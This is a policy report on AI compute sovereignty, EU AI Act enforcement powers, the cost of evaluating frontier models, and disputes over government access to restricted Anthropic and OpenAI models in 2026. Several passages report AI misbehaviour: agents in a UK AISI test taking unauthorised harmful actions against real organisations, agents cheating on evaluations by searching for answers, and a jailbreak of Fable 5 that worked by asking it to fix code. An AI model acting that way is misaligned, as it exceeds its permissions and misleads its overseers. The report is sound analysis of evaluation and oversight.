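The example also assumed that the host country would control the data centre. In practice, up to three governments may have a claim on it. The three levels in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (territory, owner and chip maker) each give a government a different kind of power.

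Three governments can exercise power over a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to a Chinese company and uses American chips. Malaysia can send inspectors, cut off the electricity or withdraw the operating permit. China can give orders to the parent company, including orders about data or customers in Malaysia. The United States can refuse licences for replacement chips and, under its November 2026 rule on rented compute, may have some control over the chips already installed. If these governments give conflicting orders, the owner has to decide which country's law to break.

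The law of the owner's home country matters most for data. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, law enforcement agencies can issue warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever the servers are. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may also apply abroad. According to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be protected from American authorities. Even with a strict confidentiality law, a host government therefore cannot promise that American authorities will not obtain its test results or the details of its power grid if it keeps them on an American company's servers.

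The host government still has power over the building when foreign law applies to the company that owns it. A US warrant can oblige the company to hand over files, but the host can still shut the data centre down. The host has less power to keep the service running. If the owner's government forbids the company to serve a particular customer, the host cannot easily run the data centre without the company's staff and software.

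To estimate how common foreign control is, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, used public information to identify the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. (An operator runs the site or sells cloud services from it, and need not own the building.) American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American-operated share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11% of total investment, and those operated by Chinese companies for 5%.

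They then combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the American government has a possible legal claim on about 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The figure is rough because it treats spending as a measure of computing power, the data end in 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. China's share is probably understated because Chinese projects are less well documented. Richardson and colleagues also stress that a legal claim is different from control, and expect that the United States would have to negotiate with the host countries before it could use many of these claims.

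Some governments are trying to bring the owner's layer under their own law. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, and aims to keep foreign providers from running the most sensitive workloads, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI that give customers more domestic control over infrastructure and data. All five sellers are American, so their packages have the same limit as the export packages that the US government promotes.

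### The European Union's power as a market

The European Union is the main example of regulatory power over AI that does not depend on having a large share of compute. It has far fewer AI chips than the United States, but its AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers train and run them. A developer that refuses to comply risks losing its European customers.

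The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the models could cause large-scale harm, must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these extra duties, as the news site Arab48 explains in an October 2026 report on the Act's enforcement. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period.

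The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It now has a series of powers, which it exercises through its AI Office:

- It can ask a developer for documents and other information (Article 91 of the Act).
- If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself (Article 92).
- It can demand that the developer reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
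- It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before and after release. If so, the EU has a legal route to early access, which most countries can get only by asking the developer.

The Commission used the first of these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August. One set of questions, on security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, went to some of the most advanced developers. The other, on copyright,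 went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Press reports such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the requests to incidents that summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models under test broke into other organisations' systems. The incidents may explain the security questions, but they had little to do with the copyright questions.

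It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, but Mätzler notes that these were titled "Simple request for information", and for some other AI products the Act makes replies to simple requests voluntary. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese developers whose headquarters, and in most cases chips, were outside the EU.

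In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, the steps it has made public against model developers are requests for information, which do not mean that a company has broken the law. Nobody yet knows whether a large developer would accept a recall, fight it in court or leave the European market.

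The EU's market size gave it the right to look inside AI models, but the EU still needs staff and equipment, including some compute, to use that right. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and it has had to negotiate with Anthropic over testing the restricted model Mythos.

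### Could a small market do the same?

Any country could copy the text of the AI Act, but whether a developer would comply depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a full inspection costs a developer €30 million in staff time, secure access and delay. The developer will accept the inspection if it earns €3 billion a year in that market, but if it earns €5 million, leaving is cheaper. A larger fine does not help a country with a small market much, because the country can collect only from property within its reach. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a serious threat only if the government can seize the money.

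Withdrawal also hurts the country that provokes it. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that companies and states which control compute can disregard other countries' rules when it matters most, unless those countries have a fallback. It recommends that these countries pool enough computing capacity to make a threat of refusal believable. The argument is reasonable, but a government that could switch to another supplier would have some of the same protection without a data centre of its own.

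Small countries can improve their position in cheaper ways. A developer that has already prepared a safety file for the EU can send a copy to another government with little extra work, so a small regulator is more likely to get the documents if it asks for the same ones in the same format. Countries can also bargain as a group, which is how the EU's small members gained powers that few of them would have had alone.

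A government can also regulate companies that have more to lose locally than the developer does. On 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A small country could put similar questions to its own banks, telephone companies and app sellers. This would help keep a product out of its market, but would not give its officials access to the model.

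A related possibility is a tax on tokens, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position*. Each country would collect the tax where people use a model, not where the model runs. With a 10% tax, a developer would owe ten cents on every dollar of tokens sold to final users in the country. The tax is meant to raise revenue, but a government could also use the records to see how much its population uses each model. Location still matters, because Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to verify the token counts, and for a country without data centres these companies are abroad. They also list a veto by the leading AI powers among the objections to their plan. A small country that tried the tax alone would need the cooperation of foreign cloud companies, and perhaps of their governments.

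## How much computing does it take to test a frontier model?

A government with the legal right to inspect a model still has to pay for the tests. Testing takes far less compute than training, but published costs from 2025 and 2026 range from about $10 for one attempt at a hacking exercise to more than $220,000 for a long series of attempts at unsolved mathematics problems.

### What testers pay for

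When a tester pays by the token, the compute bill for one model is:

tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

The tasks are the separate problems in the test, and the runs are the repeated attempts at each one. The tokens are everything the model reads and writes during a run. An agent reads far more than it writes because the history of its earlier steps is usually sent to it again at each new step. Developers charge less per token for what a model reads (input) than for what it writes (output).

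The formula leaves out the work done before the first run, such as writing the tasks and scoring rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2024 that its sets of evaluations had taken thousands of staff hours to build. At an assumed $100 an hour, 3,000 hours cost $300,000. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that even setting up a ready-made benchmark could take one person a week before the team built software to speed it up.

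Human baselines, which show how well people do on the same tasks, are another expense. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. Measuring that time with five specialists at $100 an hour would cost $10,000. An estimate costs much less but makes the comparison between people and models less certain.

### A worked example

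In a hypothetical test, a tester runs each of 200 tasks five times and uses three million tokens per run, 80% of them input. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* product page lists prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

The test has 1,000 runs and uses three billion tokens. The 2.4 billion input tokens cost $9,600 and the 600 million output tokens cost $12,000, so the total is $21,600. The average price is $7.20 per million tokens.

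The price per token can be much lower for an agent that works for hours, because when it resends the same history, the developer can reuse stored results instead of processing the text again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for these "cache reads", a twentieth of the ordinary input price. If 95% of the three billion tokens were cache reads, 4% were new input and 1% were output, the bill would fall to about $1,650, plus a charge for storing the text.

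Prices from real tests also vary this much. The best run by Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones used 100 million tokens and cost about $80, or $0.80 per million tokens, according to a figure from AISI's paper cited in the blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026). The table applies this price and the $7.20 from the example to larger evaluations.

| Evaluation (200 tasks, 5 runs each) | Tokens | Cost at $7.20 per million | Cost at $0.80 per million |
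|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million tokens a run, one model | 3 billion | $21,600 | $2,400 |
| 3 million tokens a run, five models | 15 billion | $108,000 | $12,000 |
| 30 million tokens a run, one model | 30 billion | $216,000 | $24,000 |
| 30 million tokens a run, five models | 150 billion | $1,080,000 | $120,000 |
| The same, four times a year | 600 billion | $4,320,000 | $480,000 |

The hypothetical energy ministry's grid test would use 4.72 billion tokens. This would cost about $34,000 at the higher price and $3,800 at the lower one, both much less than the salaries of the people who designed the test.

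The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had an operating budget of $15 million when the Institute for Progress (IFP) examined it. The evaluation in the first row of the table would use 0.14% of that budget at the higher price. The one in the last row would use 29% at the higher price, or about 3% at the lower price. IFP, which argues for more funding, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it.

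University researchers have much less to spend. In 2024 AISI offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000. At about $1.30 to the pound, testing one model with 30 million tokens a run at the higher price would use more than 80% of the largest grant and leave little for salaries.

### What evaluators have spent

Kapoor and colleagues ran one of the largest public comparisons of AI agents, testing nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service over 21,730 runs. The compute cost about $40,000, which is less than $2 a run and about $500 for each model on each benchmark. Their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, so the average price was about $16 per million. That is twenty times what AISI paid per token for its long run, partly because some models were expensive. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, compared with $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

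One agent program in the comparison had been given answers from the benchmark by mistake. The researchers found this out only after paying for the runs, and they had to throw the results away. A tester's budget has to allow for such failures, especially when the tests are new.

Research mathematics costs far more per task. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, so testing one model costs at most $20,400. Epoch gives the cost of the benchmark run as roughly $20,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the four other models Epoch tested solved none.

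Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets. It solved three more problems, and the total cost of all the attempts rose to over $220,000. The successful attempts at these three problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the original $300 limit would have cut off all of them. The extra attempts were less systematic than the benchmark run, so they do not give a reliable success rate at the higher budgets, but they show that a test with a $300 limit can miss an ability that a model has.

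A benchmark also becomes less useful as its answers become public. According to Epoch AI, people or AI models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Future models may have seen those solutions in training, so testers will have to leave the solved problems out when they compare models, and will eventually need new ones.

AISI's cyber tests come closer to measuring what a government needs to know. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular paid up to about $20 for most of its hard tasks and nearly $100 for a few. The paper concludes that single runs are affordable, but that testing becomes expensive because it requires many tasks and repeats.

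The Last Ones is a harder test, with 32 steps from the first look at the network to full control of it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes five runs per model with up to 100 million tokens each. In a later round, AISI found that Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Bowley puts the model's price per token at five times that of Claude Opus 4.6. If its runs used the same mix of tokens as the $80 run, ten attempts of 100 million tokens would cost about $4,000, which a small ministry could afford.

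### Why long tasks cost more

Testing a model on longer tasks takes much more computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens that any tested agent used to complete it. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rough guide is that an agent uses thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These figures rise faster than the fitted curve, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and individual tasks vary widely.

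A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's smaller cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human would need, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the most capable recent models, this length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A government that tested these models with the smaller limit would have greatly underestimated them.

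In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each extra point becomes more expensive as the limit rises. If a doubling adds four points, going from 10 million to 80 million tokens adds 12 points and can cost eight times as much.

More compute does not improve results on every test. AISI found no gain from larger budgets on a set of health questions, and thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting models to reason more made them less accurate in most of their comparisons. A tester can save money by first finding out which tests benefit from a bigger budget.

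A tester can also save money by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free program that ends the repeats once the estimate of a model's success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. If all runs cost the same, this would reduce the $21,600 in the example to between about $650 and $9,300. The savings may be smaller for expensive tests with few planned repeats. They are also likely to be smaller for dangerous abilities that a model rarely shows, because the program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

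### Falling prices and rising bills

AI is getting cheaper for most users, but testing the best models is getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates both trends using token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and prices recorded between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running a benchmark fell by a factor of about five to ten a year for models with equal scores. It rose by a factor of between three and 18 a year for whichever model had the best score, because the best models were larger and used more tokens to reason.

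The best model can become more expensive to run even as the price of inference falls. If the price of a given amount of inference falls to a tenth, but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, a run of the best model costs ten times as much as before.

The falling price helps users more than testers, because a tester may have to examine a particular model and can't switch to a newer, cheaper one with the same score. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the token price of an existing proprietary model, so waiting would rarely have made the test cheaper.

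If the rising trend continued, the $21,600 evaluation would cost between about $65,000 and $389,000 a year later. The higher figure is a poor basis for planning because the samples of record-setting models were small (seven for one benchmark and five for each of the other two). Gundlach and colleagues also found that average costs rose on a benchmark of science questions but stayed roughly constant on one for software engineering, although some models cost thousands of dollars to run on it. They expect small academic groups to have the most trouble, particularly when a study needs several models or benchmarks.

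### When a paid account is not enough

A tester can run all these tests through a paid account if the developer offers them the model. An ordinary computer can send the tasks and collect the answers, though agents may also need rented machines to work on. Other tests require either AI chips that the tester controls or help from the developer.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which can add a skill or remove a safeguard. A tester might do this to see whether a criminal could do the same. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a paid service, but they can see the examples and refuse dangerous ones. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed risky data before training. It found that removing the data was effective but might not withstand later fine-tuning. To test that, researchers need a model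 they can retrain. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had listed secure ways to fine-tune models among the tools the institute might produce.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the values it computes internally. Their work might show, for example, whether a model represents the fact that it is being tested. It requires white-box access and usually chips that can run the whole model. Tests with sensitive data, such as the energy ministry's grid data, may also require local chips.

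The formula doesn't fit these tests well, because the tester pays for chips even when they are idle, whether renting them by the hour or buying them. The cost depends mainly on the size of the model, and a small protein model may cost very little to test. The tester also needs the model's parameters, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed.

### Keeping the model contained

An agent that can write and run code needs a closed environment, so that a mistake or an attack does not reach other machines. Kapoor and colleagues ran quick trials on a local computer, used containers (lightweight sealed-off spaces on one machine) for more isolation, and rented virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, for large tests. Running hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

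Long runs make this more expensive. The $80 run on The Last Ones took about ten hours. A thousand runs of that length would take more than a year if run one after another, or about four days in 100 separate environments. Most of the machines hosting these environments need no AI chips, but somebody has to set them up and watch them.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took harmful, unauthorised action against real people and organisations over the internet, although AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. In response, AISI planned tighter control of network traffic, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and more checks on task design. These measures use staff time and can make a test slower or less realistic. A small institute testing the same agents would need the same protection as a large one, but would spread the work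 over fewer evaluations.

People also have to read the logs of what the agents did, because a high score can be misleading. Some agents in Kapoor and colleagues' tests searched online for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AI models can search the logs for suspicious cases, but this uses more tokens, and a person still has to judge the cases they flag.

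### Who is priced out

At 2025 and 2026 prices, a university or a small ministry can afford the compute for an ordinary benchmark. Running one often costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and a single long cyber exercise costs about the same. If such an institution does no testing, the reason is more likely to be a lack of staff, access or a safe test environment.

Compute becomes an obstacle when the tasks are long and the tester has to repeat them for each new model. A national institute with CAISI's budget can pay for this, but a research group with one grant may have to choose between buying tokens and paying a researcher. An institute in a poorer country could face the same choice, since developers' list prices are no lower where wages are lower. A bill of $216,000 is 1.4% of CAISI's budget but more than a fifth of a $1 million budget.

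Testing models on tasks that take people weeks could strain the larger institutes' budgets too. In one Epoch AI test that AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, which would have taken an engineer weeks. A thousand runs of that size would cost $800,000 at $0.80 per million tokens. At $7.20 per million, they would cost $7.2 million, nearly half of CAISI's budget. Testers would probably run fewer tasks, repeat each one less often, and accept a greater chance of missing a rare ability.

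Shorter attempts also make a model look safer than it is. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million.

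## Who decides which governments can test the most capable models?

On 1 December 2026, AISI, the UK's testing institute, announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. One of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, finished in a little over five hours and used about $50 worth of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A small ministry could afford the tokens, but it could not have bought the access OpenAI gave AISI, which received the model before its release and without the usual safeguards.

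The developer of a closed model decides who can test it. In 2026 the American government showed that it could overrule developers, first with an export control in June and then, according to press reports, with a private request in September. Other governments had to negotiate, sometimes with the developer and sometimes with Washington as well.

### Levels of access

The most basic level of access is the public service, which developers offer only in countries on their lists. Anthropic's list includes the United Arab Emirates, according to the technology site tbreak. A government in a listed country can learn how the public model behaves, including how well it handles local languages and which requests it refuses, but the developer may keep a record of the tests. Anthropic stores customer data from Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026, for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round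 the safeguards.

In a restricted release, only organisations the developer has approved can use the model. Anthropic released its Mythos models this way through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders that had about 200 members in June, according to Techzine. Members learn what the model can find in their own software and networks, which may not be enough for an evaluator who wants to study the model itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders, and reports that some security researchers do not know exactly what kind of access they have.

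Pre-release access lets testers find problems while the developer can still fix them. In the weeks before the launch of Fable 5, the American government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a method of bypassing the safeguards for a wide range of requests. Yet three days after the launch, a report of a narrower method led to a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. RUSI warns against assuming that pre-release access is inherently better, because tests differ from real use.

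Some approved testers get a version with fewer safeguards. According to Quartz, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 uses programs called classifiers to block answers on high-risk subjects such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 runs without some of these restrictions. Testers can use Fable 5 to measure how well the classifiers work and Mythos 5 to measure how much an attacker would gain by defeating them.

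The Zero Energy result came from a test of the second kind. OpenAI points out that it released the model with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested. The simulated company also had no human defenders, so the result could overstate what a customer could do to a real company. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that some British business networks may now be at risk, and advised organisations to disconnect any system that does not need the internet. The NCSC could give this warning because a British body had tested the model without its safeguards.

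Testers need white-box access to study a model's internal workings or retrain it freely. This access carries an extra risk for developers, because anyone who stole the parameters would have the whole model. The public disputes of 2026 were about the other levels of access.

A government can have good access in one respect and poor access in another. In September 2026, for example, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, but three months later than the first approved users. There is also no agreed standard for how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but, according to RUSI, does not define the term.

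### One European tester in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its skill at finding software flaws. The company chose 12 American technology companies as the core of Project Glasswing and also gave the model to about 40 other organisations. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

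According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test Mythos. ENISA declined to comment. The European Commission's AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the code of practice, but did not answer when asked whether it had access to the model.

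There are several explanations for the difference. The Decoder attributes it mainly to expertise, because AISI had more than 100 technical staff, could pay above standard rates and had already tested at least 16 models. The law also mattered. Laura Caroli, who worked on the drafting of the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the EU had no binding hold over Anthropic because the company had not put the model on the European market. (Under the EU's guidelines, a model that a developer uses only internally can still count as being on the market, if that use is essential to a product or service sold in the EU.)

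RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. If that is right, the Commission's legal powers may have made voluntary access harder to get, and developers may have found AISI easier to deal with because it had no such powers. A single comparison isn't enough to confirm this, since AISI also had the stronger technical team. A shortage of chips is less likely to explain the difference in access, because the UK also has only a small share of the world's AI chips.

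### The export control of 12 June

Anthropic launched two successors to Mythos Preview on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to organisations that already had the preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic published the terms the same day, and an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so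 it switched off both models for all customers.

This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review. Export controls can cover foreigners inside the United States because the law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. As written, the order also covered the British officials who had helped test Fable 5. It made no exception for allied governments or foreign organisations that used Mythos for defence.

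The reason for the order is less well established. According to Anthropic, the letter did not detail the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The method was to ask the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. InfoQ cites reports that Amazon's security team had brought the jailbreak to the White House. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and the model to return to general release as soon as possible. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in describing the flaw as minor.

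The order also ended ENISA's first attempt to get Mythos. Anthropic had offered it to the agency in late May, after the EU lobbied for it, but told the agency in June that access was no longer possible. Some members of Project Glasswing kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations. Foreign governments still could not get the more powerful version without further negotiation, even though the formal ban on foreigners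 had ended.

### September's disputes

ENISA received Mythos 5 on or shortly before 10 September, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing it. The talks had lasted more than three months, partly over the type and scope of access, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. ENISA already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, a Commission spokesperson told MLex. The EU's difficulties in getting access therefore depended on the developer as well as on the US government.

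By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it had released to a set of American organisations on 1 September. It said it was working with the American government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. The Commission confirmed that ENISA would not receive the new version. The Indian Express reported that AISI, in a letter published that month, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

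AISI's exclusion from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 is thus confirmed, but the reasons for it are not. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that it had not verified the Financial Times report and that Anthropic had not explained its decision.

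A wider dispute followed on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It covered models that the companies had launched two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could presumably still buy access to the public versions, but it could no longer test those models before launch.

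The evidence for this request comes from unnamed officials. A senior American official explained it to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. They were on opposite sides of the dispute, so the request probably happened. However, nobody has published its text, the two companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

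### October and after

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, included no immediate comment from the American side or the companies. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was "very confident" that this would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not name the other models, so his statement did not show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

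Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The dates of the request and its withdrawal are not public, so AISI may have been without access for more or less time.

The British government has since announced another £120 million for AISI, on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and develop treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the lab up to £100 million in kind and "trusted access" to models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. This gives the UK another route to some restricted models, but the lab is meant to use them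 for defence, and access still depends on two American companies.

The Zero Energy test suggests that pre-release access was working again by November, at least for OpenAI's models. AISI plans to run the test on models from other companies.

### Executive Order 14409

The American government's priority has a written basis in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order sets up a process with three main steps.

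First, American agencies design a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it, and these become "covered frontier models". Second, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Third, the government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early.

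The order does not mention foreign governments, so a foreign safety institute can at best be one of the trusted partners. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March and launch it on 15 March. The American government could start testing on 30 January, more than six weeks before the launch. If AISI were an ordinary partner, it would have two weeks. An institute that the two sides did not choose would have no time to test the model before the launch.

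An early draft reportedly gave the American government 90 days, but the administration cut this to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A longer period would have delayed both the developers' sales and foreign tests.

Developers do not have to take part, and the order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created one by order anyway, because the order cites no law allowing it and the courts would block it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss important models if big developers decline to join or the agencies define covered models too narrowly.

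The details are in a separate framework that the agencies had to prepare by 1 August. They finished it that month, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The center quotes a broad description of the covered models, which refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The government had still not published the framework by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Allied officials were therefore negotiating access without being able to read the rules.

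### How voluntary is the American system?

Before June, the American and British testing bodies both relied on voluntary agreements with developers. The American standards agency NIST had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after their release. Britain's AISI has similar agreements but no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

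The export control of 12 June changed the American position. It did not depend on the executive order, and Anthropic treated it as binding. After that, a developer that turned down a White House request had to consider whether another ban might follow. A ban could take its best products off the market worldwide, while if it turned down AISI it would lose some free testing and British goodwill. RUSI adds that companies want American government contracts, and that Anthropic was in a weak position because the Department of War had already labelled it a supply-chain risk.

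In July CNBC reported that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter, but the White House has said participation is voluntary. Anthropic's announcements partly support the sources' account, since the company said it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations after the government approved this.

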